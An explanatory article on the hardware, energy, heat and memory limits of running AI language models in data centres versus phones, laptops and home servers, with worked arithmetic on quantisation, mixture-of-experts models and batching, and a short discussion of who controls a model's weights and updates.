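# Running AI models in data centres or on many local devices: energy, heat, reliability and oversight

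## Where AI models run and who controls them

An AI language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Engineers call running a finished model inference, as distinct from training, the much longer process that produces the model. Inference can happen anywhere with a fast enough chip, enough memory and electricity. Most of it happens in data centres, large buildings full of computers that serve many customers at once. But a model can also run on a laptop or phone, on a few desktop machines that share the work, or on a server that a company has attached to the outside of a house.

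Whether an AI model runs in a data centre or on many local devices affects how much electricity an answer takes, where the heat ends up and what happens when a machine breaks. It also affects how far anyone can monitor the model, correct it or switch it off. All of this depends on both where the hardware is and who controls the software on it. People often treat these as the same thing, which causes a lot of confusion.

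### From a typed question to an answer

When someone types "Why does my bread collapse in the oven?" into a chat window, software first cuts the text into tokens, the units of text that a language model takes in and produces. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token is about three quarters of a word in English, so the eight-word question is about eleven tokens. The chat program adds other tokens, for instance to mark where each message begins. A 300-word answer is about 400 tokens.

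The tokens then pass through the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, often many billions of them. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone who has the file containing them and a large enough machine can run it. Answering the bread question does not change the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, notes that the same file stays unchanged across millions of requests.

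Most of an AI model's arithmetic runs on an accelerator, a chip that performs many multiplications at once. This is usually a graphics processor (GPU), but Google also designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. Laptops and phones contain smaller accelerators.

Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the accelerator processes all the tokens of the prompt together and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, decode, it produces the rest one at a time. Each new token becomes input for the next, until the model produces a special token that marks the end, as *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes. The answer about bread therefore takes roughly 400 passes through the model, and no pass can start before the previous one has finished.

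Prefill and decode strain different parts of the machine. In prefill, the chip multiplies the weights by a whole block of tokens, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In decode, it works on one new token at a time, and for each one it must fetch the weights from memory again (the whole set, or in some designs a selected part). It must also fetch the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them. This cache grows with the length of the conversation. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, conclude that arithmetic speed often limits prefill while memory limits decode. A user who submits a long document therefore sees a pause before the first word appears, and then the rest of the answer arrives at a steady pace.

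Many recent models produce "reasoning" tokens before the visible answer, so a two-line reply may have taken hundreds of decode passes or more. OpenAI counts and bills these tokens as output.

Large operators often run prefill and decode on separate machines, so that each phase gets hardware that suits it. Personal computers often have to run both phases on the same hardware, which is the starting point for *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for a home machine that could run very large models.

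During inference, a model can answer each person's question independently of the others. In training, by contrast, thousands of chips work on the same set of weights and must keep exchanging results so that they all continue from the same numbers. According to Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?*, training the most capable models still requires centralised, high-speed infrastructure for this reason. In inference the weights are fixed, so an operator can put copies in Ohio and Oregon that need not communicate with each other, and send each request to whichever is free or nearby.

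Whole copies of a model are easy to spread across a country because requests are independent of each other. Spreading the pieces of one copy is much harder, because the work within a request is interdependent. Ma and Patterson note that the weights of large models no longer fit on one chip, so several chips have to share each pass and send one another small, frequent messages. Delay on those messages slows every token.

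### Watts and watt-hours

A watt measures power, the rate at which a device draws electricity at a given moment. A watt-hour measures energy, the amount it has drawn over a period. The two are linked by a simple product:

energy (watt-hours) = power (watts) × time (hours)

*Measuring electricity*, a guide from the US Energy Information Administration, gives the example of a 40-watt light bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours, or 0.2 kilowatt-hours, over five hours. Most household electricity bills use kilowatt-hours. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt a million and a gigawatt a billion.

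Confusing power with energy leads to mistakes about AI, because a machine that draws less power can still use more energy per answer if it is slow enough. In *Intelligence per Watt*, a Stanford-led comparison of AI on local and data-centre hardware, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested accelerators that draw between 145 and 1,000 watts. If a 145-watt machine took a minute to answer, it would use 145 × 60 ÷ 3,600, or about 2.4 watt-hours. A 1,000-watt chip that took five seconds would use 1,000 × 5 ÷ 3,600, or about 1.4 watt-hours. The wattages come from the study, but the times are invented for illustration.

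Wires, fuses, cooling equipment and grid connections must be able to handle the highest power a device will draw, even if it draws that much for only ten minutes a day. The electricity bill depends mostly on the total energy used. The figure in "100-megawatt data centre" refers to power demand. At full power, the data centre would use 100 megawatt-hours of energy every hour.

### Five arrangements

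Most people use AI models that run in shared data centres. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe this as the predominant way of handling questions to language models. When someone asks a chatbot a question, it goes to a data centre that may be hundreds of kilometres away, and the answer comes back. The company behind the chatbot chooses the model, sets the rules around it and replaces it when a better version is ready.

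People who run AI on their own phone, laptop or desktop choose the model themselves. *Ditching the cloud for local AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) is a journalist's account of processing millions of tokens a day on two mini PCs, partly to save on providers' fees. Running a model locally depends on somebody having published its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. Many people call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and pipeline, so outsiders can run and alter the model but not rebuild it. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but cannot take them back once other people have copied them.

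Pooled devices are several machines that share the work of running models, whether in one room or across the internet. *How and Why We Bought 4x DGX Sparks* (Ellis, 2026) describes how Ellis's software company, OpenFaaS, bought two small desktop AI computers, joined them with a fast cable, and later added two more. Ellis found the second pair "painful and hard to justify", but together the four machines could hold models too large for any single consumer GPU. The company bought the machines partly for privacy, since every token sent to a cloud model goes to the provider.

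A hosted home server is installed at a household but belongs to a company. SPAN (2026), a maker of smart electrical panels, announced one that sits outside a house and provides computing capacity for sale to cloud companies. *Startups are installing tiny data centers in people's homes* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Heata, a British start-up, has put servers for general cloud computing in about 100 homes, where they also heat the household's water. The households do not choose what either company's servers compute.

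Hybrid routing sends easy requests to a small local model and hard ones to a data centre. Recent iPhones work roughly this way. Apple has a family of five models, two of which run on the device and three on the company's servers. According to All Things How, software that Apple calls the system orchestrator selects a model or tool based on the app and the task. Where a request runs also depends on the phone. The Decoder reported that the most capable on-device model needs an iPhone 17 Pro or an iPhone Air, and that without the right hardware many features run only on Apple's servers, with more delay.

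| Arrangement | Where the hardware stands | Who controls the software and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data centre | In a large building that serves many customers | The provider of the service, or a tenant who runs an open-weight model on rented machines |
| User-owned device | On the owner's desk or in a pocket | The owner |
| Pooled devices | In one home or office, or in many places across the internet | The owners, within whatever rules the shared software sets |
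| Hosted home server | At a household | The company that owns the server and the customers who rent it |
| Hybrid routing | Partly on a personal device, partly in a data centre | On an iPhone, Apple; in a home-made system, the owner for the local model and the provider for the remote one |

### Why location and control come apart

Controlling a model here means being able to choose which weights to load, set the filters around the model, keep or delete records of its use, update it and stop it. Someone who has the hardware at home can stop the model by unplugging the hardware, but does not automatically have any other control over it.

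Servers hosted at people's homes can be physically dispersed but centrally controlled. A single operator can manage machines in a thousand gardens from one office and move work between them. Correcting or withdrawing a model on such a network is therefore more like doing so in a data centre.

An open-weight model can run in a central data centre without its developer controlling how it is used. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) records that both appeared at the same time for direct download and through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. If a firm rents accelerators in a data centre and loads the larger model, the firm rather than OpenAI decides how to retrain it and which safeguards to keep, and OpenAI cannot see what the firm does with it. Tse and colleagues describe open release as a shift of the capacity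 for oversight from the original developer to the people downstream.

The reversal is only partial because the cloud company still owns the machines, knows who pays for them and can close the account. If the firm instead uses a ready-made service, in which the cloud company runs the open-weight model, the cloud company keeps even more control. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, as Tse and colleagues point out, so many people who want them will probably rent rather than use home computers.

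The iPhone is an intermediate case. Its owner has the hardware, but Apple selects the models and the rule that routes requests between them. A feature that "runs locally" does its computing on the device, but someone other than the device's owner may decide what the model does.

As a rough guide, electricity use, heat and delay depend mainly on where the hardware is, while the ability to inspect, correct or withdraw a model depends mainly on who controls it. Privacy and security depend on both location and control.

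### Why the question is live in 2026

In most parts of the United States, a 100-megawatt data centre now has to wait four to seven years for substation upgrades, according to Scientific American. Many sites also meet local opposition, and Rogelberg describes protests and complaints about noise, water use and rising electricity bills. Klawans (2026), in *The next AI data center could be in your own home*, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. Meanwhile, the models that people can run for themselves have become much better. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at only a few months. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested models small enough for local hardware on a large set of single questions; the best such model of 2023 handled 23.2 percent of them successfully, and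 the best of 2025 handled 71.3 percent. People have also begun to use home computers that stay on all day to run personal agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out errands over many steps. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list OpenClaw and Hermes Agent among the open-source agents designed to run on the user's own device. An agent at home can still send its questions to a model in a data centre. One reason to do so is that local models trailed the best cloud models by up to 45 percentage points on work such as using tools, planning over many steps and processing long documents, according to Saad-Falcon and colleagues' web summary of the same study.

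## What limits a phone, laptop or home computer

A model has to fit in the device's memory, and the device has to read that memory fast enough to answer at a reasonable pace. Long prompts also require a lot of arithmetic, which heats the chip and drains the battery. A few lines of multiplication give a rough estimate of which models a given device can run and how fast.

### Fitting a model into memory

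The space that a model's weights take up depends on how many there are and how precisely the file records each one:

weight size (bytes) = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model's weights are individual numbers called parameters, which developers often publish at 16 bits each. At that precision, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes (GB), more memory than most home computers have. Reducing the number of bits per parameter is called quantisation. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 16 GB.

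A "4-bit" file is usually a little larger than the formula gives, because it also contains scaling factors for converting the short numbers back into longer ones. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, lists a 27-billion-parameter model at 15 GB, or about 4.4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 32-billion-parameter model needs nearly 18 GB. The 16 GB figure is therefore slightly low, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

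The machine also needs room for the key-value cache:

cache size (bytes) = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

Each token passes through a series of calculation stages called layers. Within a layer, several "heads" compare the current token with earlier ones in parallel. For these comparisons, the software stores two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, which accounts for the 2. The head size is the length of each list.

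Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters, has 64 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes to the cache, or about a quarter of a megabyte. A short question therefore needs little memory, but 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 English words, need 8.4 GB. The weights and cache together then take up more than 24 GB, before counting the operating system and other open programs, which is too much for a laptop with 24 GB of memory and only just fits on one with 32 GB.

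Developers have found ways to shrink the cache. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 heads that look up earlier tokens, but they share 8 sets of keys and values. Without this sharing, the same 32,000 tokens would need 67 GB. Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of sharing on a data-centre GPU in *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths*. When they lengthened the context from 128 to 1,800 tokens, the energy per generated token rose by 17 to 18 percent in two models without sharing and by 3 to 4 percent in two models with it.

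Mistral-7B, one of the models with sharing, also has a sliding window, so each token draws directly on only a fixed number of recent tokens. Chkir and colleagues attribute the flat result partly to this window, but it is 4,096 tokens long and would not have had any effect in tests this short. The sharing probably explains the result by itself. A window does help with long documents because it limits the size of the cache, but the model can then use older text only indirectly.

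Even a home computer with 512 GB of memory can run out when a prompt is long. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran some of the biggest open-weight models on an Apple desktop of that size. A 3-bit copy of one of them, Kimi K2.5, ran out of memory at around 60,000 tokens. The best local models passed between none and half of the tests that asked them to find errors in a simulation, which had prompts of 80,000 to 146,000 tokens. Leitch attributes these results mainly to memory limits on long prompts.

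### Reading the weights for every token

Because the chip rereads the weights for every new token, its memory bandwidth (the amount of data it can read per second) puts a ceiling on decode speed for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Apple's M4 Max, a high-end laptop and desktop chip from 2024, can read 546 GB per second from memory. A dense model uses all of its weights for every token, so the chip must read 16 GB per token to run one with 32 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. The M4 Max therefore can't generate more than 546 ÷ 16, or about 34, tokens per second, however fast its arithmetic is. A 400-token answer takes at least about 12 seconds.

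Phone makers rarely publish memory bandwidth, but judging by the memory chips in recent high-end phones, it is roughly 60 to 85 GB per second. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 GB. It would not fit on most of these phones, and if it did, it would produce at most about five tokens a second. A 4-billion-parameter model takes up 2 GB and could reach 30 to 40. Among the data-centre chips that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested, Nvidia's H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second and its B200 reads 8, which would limit the 16 GB model to 300 and 500 tokens a second. A data centre can also use each reading of the weights for many users' requests, which a machine with one user usually can't do.

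Measured speeds come fairly close to the ceiling set by memory bandwidth for mid-sized and large dense models. Hugging Face reports 8 to 12 tokens a second on an M4 Max for models with 70 billion parameters. These models must read about 40 GB from memory for each token, so their ceiling is just under 14 tokens a second. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 small models on a mid-range gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4060 Ti, with 15 prompts repeated three times. Mistral-7B averaged 57 tokens a second. The card can read 288 GB per second and the compressed model is about 4 GB, so the ceiling is about 70.

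A long conversation lowers the maximum generation speed because the chip has to read the cache as well as the weights. With 32,000 tokens in the 32-billion-parameter model's cache, the chip must read 24.4 GB per token instead of 16 GB, which cuts the M4 Max's limit by about a third, from 34 tokens a second to 22. Hugging Face reports a similar slowdown in practice, with decoding 30 to 50 percent slower on Apple's M4 Max and M5 Max once the context passes about 10,000 tokens.

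### Long prompts and agents

Arithmetic speed matters mainly in prefill, when each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × prompt tokens

For a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a 32,000-token document, this comes to about 2 quadrillion operations. A laptop chip that sustained 20 trillion operations a second would need about 100 seconds to produce the first word, while a data-centre accelerator that sustained 500 trillion would need about four seconds. These speeds are round numbers for illustration. The actual waits are longer because the model also compares every token with all the earlier ones, and that work grows with the square of the document's length.

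This hardly matters for short questions. Zähl and colleagues cite measurements by Maliakel and colleagues in which decode took up to 91 percent of the total time and barely slowed when the clock speed of the GPU's arithmetic units was lowered.

An agent puts more text through prefill with each step it takes. To fix a bug, for example, it might read several files, run a test, read the error message and then open another file. Software can keep the cache for the unchanged part of the conversation and process only the new text. But the cache then occupies memory for the whole session, and a change near the beginning forces the machine to recompute everything after it.

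Leitch timed very large models on the 512 GB desktop as they read a passage and turned it into a diagram of causes and effects. For the main configurations, the average time per test, including both prefill and decode, was between 110 and 261 seconds, even after Leitch left out requests that had hung for over an hour.

Small machines run even small models slowly without a suitable accelerator. In *Scaling Laws for Energy Efficiency of Local LLMs*, Alvarez, Genuardi and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on the general-purpose processors of a MacBook Pro and a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, each with 8 GB of memory. They used 19 prompts, each extending the one before, and found that the processor's workload rose roughly in line with prompt length. The average prompt took 13 seconds on the MacBook and 88 seconds on the Raspberry Pi. The MacBook would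 probably have been faster if the test had used its GPU.

Chip makers have begun to work on prefill in particular. Apple (2026) advertises "up to 4.3x faster AI performance" for its new Mac Studio desktop, whose GPU cores contain additional circuits for AI arithmetic. Memory bandwidth has improved much less. The fastest version reads 1.2 terabytes per second, about one and a half times as much as the M3 Ultra chip it replaces (Brecher, *Apple enthüllt Mac Studio mit Apple M5 Ultra*). Most of the advertised gain must therefore come from faster arithmetic. Owners should notice it when they submit a long document, and much less while the answer appears.

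### Heat and battery

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. When the chip gets too hot, its control software lowers the clock speed until the temperature stabilises, a process called thermal throttling. A desktop computer has large fans and metal fins to carry heat away, a thin laptop has small ones, and a phone has no fan. A phone can shed only a few watts for long periods without becoming unpleasant to hold, so it may answer one question quickly but slow down if the owner then asks it to summarise fifty emails.

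The gaming card that Zähl and colleagues tested drew between 63 and 130 watts on average while answering, depending on the model, and warmed up quickly from about 41 °C. A desktop computer can get rid of that much heat but a phone can't, which is one reason phone chips have to be so much slower.

Throttling probably slows prefill more than decode, at least at first. Maliakel and colleagues found that lowering the clock speed of the arithmetic units barely slowed decode, so a hot laptop may take noticeably longer to start its answer but still write it at nearly the usual pace. This would not hold if the device also slowed its memory to save power.

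Battery life is a separate limit. The MacBook that Alvarez and colleagues used drew up to 43 watts. Its battery holds about 58 watt-hours, so at that rate it would last about 80 minutes (58 ÷ 43 hours). Occasional questions use far less energy, but a laptop running an agent all afternoon needs to be plugged in.

Reasoning makes both problems worse because it keeps the chip busy longer. In Zähl and colleagues' tests, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model drew similar power with reasoning on or off, but took about 29 seconds per prompt with it on and about 8 seconds with it off.

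### What quantisation costs

To quantise a model, software divides the weights into small groups and works out a scale for each group. It then replaces every weight with the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels. Four bits allow 16 levels, so if the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the levels are 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.3. The model runs with millions of small rounding errors, most of which have little effect on the answer.

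Quantising the weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they need to a quarter and raises the decode ceiling fourfold. Prefill gains less, because much of the software for home computers converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying them. Quantising the key-value cache from 16 bits to 8 would halve its size, from 8.4 GB to 4.2 GB in the earlier example.

The loss of accuracy at 4 bits seems to be small on average. Hugging Face puts the loss at 1 to 3 points for dense models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. The best laptop models of May 2026 score in the forties on that index. Leitch compared a 4-bit copy of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model (about 230 GB) with a 6-bit copy (301 GB). Both passed 62 percent of 53 tests with the same settings.

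This comparison isn't very sensitive, because one test is worth almost two percentage points, there was no uncompressed version to compare against, and the two copies ran on different software. Leitch found that the choice of software mattered more than the number of bits. Two 4-bit copies of another model, DeepSeek V3.2, both passed 70 percent of the tests overall, but on the 18 tests of whether a model keeps to the required format, one copy passed 17 and the other passed 11. Someone who needs a model for one job should test the exact file and software they plan to use, since performance on that job can change a lot even when the average doesn't.

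A developer can avoid most of the loss by preparing the model for low precision from the start. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights already at about 4 bits, so a laptop runs the same weights as a data centre.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the weights sit in separate blocks called experts. For each token, a small part of the model called the router selects a few of these blocks, and the chip skips the rest. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore distinguish between total parameters, which determine how much storage a model needs, and active parameters, which determine how much work each token takes.

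OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, but only 5.1 billion are active for each token. It needs 63 GB of memory. According to Hugging Face, it runs at 40 to 60 tokens a second on an M4 Max, about five times as fast as dense models with 70 billion parameters, and scores far higher. Having fewer active parameters also reduces the arithmetic in prefill.

The speed is still well below the ceiling of around 210 tokens a second, which is what memory bandwidth would allow when 5.1 billion parameters take up about 2.6 GB at 4 bits. As the amount of reading shrinks, other work starts to take up most of the time, such as selecting the experts, reading the cache and starting each layer's calculation. Very small dense models show the same pattern. The smallest that Zähl and colleagues tested, with half a billion parameters, produced 329 tokens a second, less than half of what the card's memory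 bandwidth would allow.

Mixture-of-experts models make no difference to the memory limit, because any expert might be needed for the next token. They also tend to be less accurate than dense models of a similar size. The scores that Hugging Face lists include two pairs from the same families:

| Model | Type | Size at 4 bits | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | Dense | 15 GB | 46 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | Mixture of experts, 3 billion active | 19 GB | 43 |
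| Gemma 4 31B | Dense | 17 GB | 39 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Mixture of experts, 4 billion active | 14 GB | 31 |

Whether a dense model or a mixture-of-experts model is the better choice depends on the machine. A gaming card has little memory but reads it quickly, so it suits a dense model. A computer with plenty of slower memory can store a large mixture-of-experts model and run it at a comfortable speed.

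When a model doesn't quite fit in memory, some software leaves part of it on the computer's solid-state drive and reads that part when needed. This works better for a mixture-of-experts model, because each token needs only a fraction of the file. Tsai (*Mac Studio 2026*, 2026) quotes an estimate by the journalist Federico Viticci that a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, would run at about 17 tokens a second on a Mac mini with 16 GB of memory. The model's 4-bit file is larger than 16 GB.

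Quantisation and mixture-of-experts designs work well together. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. At 4 bits it would take up 142 GB, too much for any MacBook. A programmer known as antirez made a version that stores most of the experts at about 2 bits each and keeps the more sensitive parts at 8 bits. This version takes up 80.8 GB and fits on a laptop with 128 GB of memory.

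Hugging Face ranks this as the smartest model that a MacBook could run in May 2026, with a score of 47 against 46 for the dense Qwen3.6 27B. But the scores come from the full-precision versions that companies host online. According to the article, a 2-bit mixture loses somewhat more accuracy than an ordinary 4-bit file. On a laptop, the Qwen model might well score higher while using less than a fifth of the memory.

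### Devices and memory prices at the end of 2026

Recent high-end phones mostly have between 8 and 16 GB of memory, which the model has to share with the operating system and other apps. The basic version of Apple's M6 MacBook Pro, released in October 2026, costs $1,999 and has 16 GB, and only the versions with 24 or 32 GB have faster memory (Tsai, 2026). Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second, according to the hardware listing site TensorFeed.

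| Device | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Decode ceiling for a 16 GB dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent high-end phone | 8–16 GB | Roughly 60–85 GB/s | Does not fit |
| MacBook Pro (M6), basic version | 16 GB | 153 GB/s | Does not fit |
| MacBook Pro (M6), larger versions | 24 or 32 GB | 170 GB/s | 11 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro (M5 Max) | Up to 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 38 tokens/s |
| PC with a GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB on the card | 1,792 GB/s | 112 tokens/s |
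| Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) | 96–512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 75 tokens/s |
| Nvidia H200 (data centre) | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 300 tokens/s |

Most phones and laptops people already own are older or cheaper than these. A laptop with 8 GB of memory can run models of up to about 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and a model that size leaves little memory for anything else.

More memory is expensive. The Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra chip starts at $5,499 with 96 GB, and Tsai quotes the blogger John Gruber's complaint that the next step up is 256 GB for another $4,000. That is $25 per additional gigabyte. Stout reports in *Mac Studio M5 Max, M5 Ultra* that the cheapest Mac Studio now costs $2,499, 25 percent more than before. Joining several machines also adds memory, but it slows them down in other ways.

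Data centres are a large part of the reason for these prices, since they need the same kinds of chips, including DRAM, the main working memory in computers and phones. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers* reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide DRAM revenue rose by 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose by about 4 percent. Revenue per unit therefore rose to about four and a half times its level a year earlier. Some of that increase may reflect a shift towards the more expensive memory that AI accelerators use, so it doesn't measure the change in what shoppers pay. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will account for 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

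Memory prices are still rising, although more slowly. TrendForce forecasts that the contract prices manufacturers pay will rise by 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20 percent for flash in the last quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). For 2027, it forecasts smaller DRAM increases in each quarter (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026), which compound to between 8 and 31 percent over the year.

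The supply of memory for personal devices may also shrink. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, reports that memory makers are moving production towards servers, which could leave less for PCs in 2027. Phone makers are already producing fewer phones as their memory costs rise. If this continues, ordinary buyers may not get much more memory, although the models that fit in a given amount will keep improving.

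### How far behind the frontier

The best-known estimate of how far home models lag behind the leading ones comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In August 2025 it compared models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card that then cost less than $2,500, with leading models on several benchmarks. The home models matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the lag may be longer in everyday use, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

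A more recent estimate of the gap is shorter, but it covers open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its *Open-weight models* gives an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of around three months. The leading open-weight models are far too large for a gaming card or an ordinary laptop, so the four-month gap mostly applies to models that a company could run on rented or very expensive hardware.

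The data behind the May analysis also allow a rough update for home computers, because they include a hosted version of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a model small enough to fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. Released in February 2026, it scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 142.0, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147.3. The home-sized model therefore falls between closed models that were 12 and 10 months old, at the slow end of the earlier estimate. This comparison uses only one home-sized model, and its score has a margin of error of several points and doesn't include any loss from quantisation.

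Models that run on the same hardware have nonetheless improved quickly. The maximum memory of a MacBook Pro stayed at 128 GB from late 2023 to May 2026. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the index score of the best model that fits in that memory rose from 10 to 47, according to a Hugging Face article. The article takes these scores too literally when it describes the rise as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. At that pace, the score would pass 100, the top of the scale, in less than a year.

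Osman (2026) made a less optimistic forecast in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicting that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open-weight models, in roughly 18 months. GLM 5.2 was some way behind the best closed models, so the prediction implies that home computers will trail the frontier by more than a year and a half, compared with Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months. Both figures could be right if small models do better on benchmarks than in real work, as Epoch AI suspects.

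## Electricity per answer at the chip

A home computer reads its model's weights once for every token it produces for its one user. A data-centre chip can read the weights once and produce a token for each of several dozen people, which is called batching. Batching explains more of the difference in electricity per answer than chip quality does.

Energy per token is small, so most studies give it in joules. A joule is one watt for one second, and 3,600 joules make a watt-hour. At one joule per token, a 400-token answer takes 400 joules, or 0.11 watt-hours. Most studies measured only the accelerator, so their figures leave out the energy used by the rest of the machine, by the machine when idle and by the building around it.

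### Sharing one reading of the weights

In each decode pass, a server produces one new token for every user in the batch. The chip fetches the weights once and multiplies them by all the users' latest tokens. It also draws a certain amount of power for as long as the pass lasts, however many users there are. The users share both of these costs. Each user also adds a separate cost, because the chip has to read that user's key-value cache and do that user's arithmetic. Roughly, then:

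energy per token ≈ (energy to read the weights + fixed power × time per pass) ÷ users in the batch + energy for one user's own cache and arithmetic

Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026) measured the size of each part in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*. They ran three dense models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two kinds of Nvidia server chip, varied the number of users and conversation length, and fitted a formula of this form to the results. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on a GH200 chip, the fit gives about 0.12 joules per gigabyte of weights, 0.18 joules per gigabyte of cache, 140 watts for the duration of the pass, and 0.012 joules per token for everything else.

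At 16 bits per parameter, the chip reads about 14 GB of this model's weights in each pass, which takes 14 × 0.12, or 1.7 joules. If the pass takes 10 milliseconds, the fixed power adds 140 × 0.01, or 1.4 joules. The users share this total of 3.1 joules. A user whose conversation is 4,000 tokens long has a cache of about 0.23 GB, which takes 0.04 joules to read. Adding the 0.012 joules for everything else brings the energy used for that user alone to about 0.05 joules.

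| Users in the batch | Shared cost per token (joules) | User's own cost (joules) | Total (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10 | 0.05 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A 400-token answer takes 0.35 watt-hours for a single user and 0.011 watt-hours in a batch of 64. Going from 1 user to 16 cuts the energy per token by a factor of 13, and going on to 64 cuts it by a further factor of 2.5. At 64 users, each answer's share of the energy common to the whole batch is about equal to the energy that answer needs on its own, so any larger batch could save at most about half of what is left.

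With longer conversations, the curve levels off at fewer users. At 16,000 tokens per conversation, the energy for each user's own conversation rises to about 0.18 joules per token, which equals the shared part at 17 or 18 users.

This arithmetic is approximate. Niu and colleagues fitted these numbers on batches of 4 to 32, so the rows for 1 and 64 users are extrapolations, and a real pass takes longer as the batch grows. Within the tested range, the calculation closely matches measurement. For 12 users with about 6,000 tokens each, it gives 0.33 joules per token, and the measured figure was 0.323.

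The full formula was even more accurate. Its predictions were within 3.73 percent of the average measurement for each set-up across 374 test runs not used for fitting. Separate measurements of memory traffic confirmed the formula's premise that the chips read the weights once per pass and each user's cache once per token, with almost no other traffic.

The time term can have a large effect. When Niu and colleagues lengthened the conversations of those 12 users from about 6,000 tokens to about 10,000, energy per token almost doubled, from 0.323 to 0.609 joules. The larger cache accounts for only a small part of the increase. The software appears to have switched to a slower mode once a conversation passed 8,192 tokens, so the chip drew its fixed power for longer.

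### Measured savings

Measured gains from batching vary widely because studies use different baselines. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 language, image and video models in 1,858 set-ups on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. Larger batches can cut the energy per token to between a third and a fifth of its starting value before it levels off. One coding model approached this plateau at a batch of about 512 on a single B200. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, was still becoming more efficient when its eight B200s ran out of memory for more users.

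The curve flattens at large batch sizes. In the study's figures for Qwen 3 32B on one B200, energy use fell from 0.209 joules per token at a batch of 128 to 0.151 at 512, so quadrupling the batch size saved only 28 percent. Some batches in the study were as small as 8 to 16, but that is still well above the single request a home computer typically handles. The range of three to five therefore probably misses the steepest part of the curve.

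In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) compared full batches with one request at a time, using seven set-ups on a server with eight H100s. Single requests used 6.6 times as much energy per token on average, with a range from 2.9 to 18.5. With one request at a time, the server produced tokens 11 times more slowly but its power fell by a factor of only 1.5, so most of the electricity went on keeping the chips running for a single user. The average gain from batching was well short of the thirtyfold gain in the worked example. The questions came from mathematics and programming tests that call for long answers, so large caches probably limited the saving.

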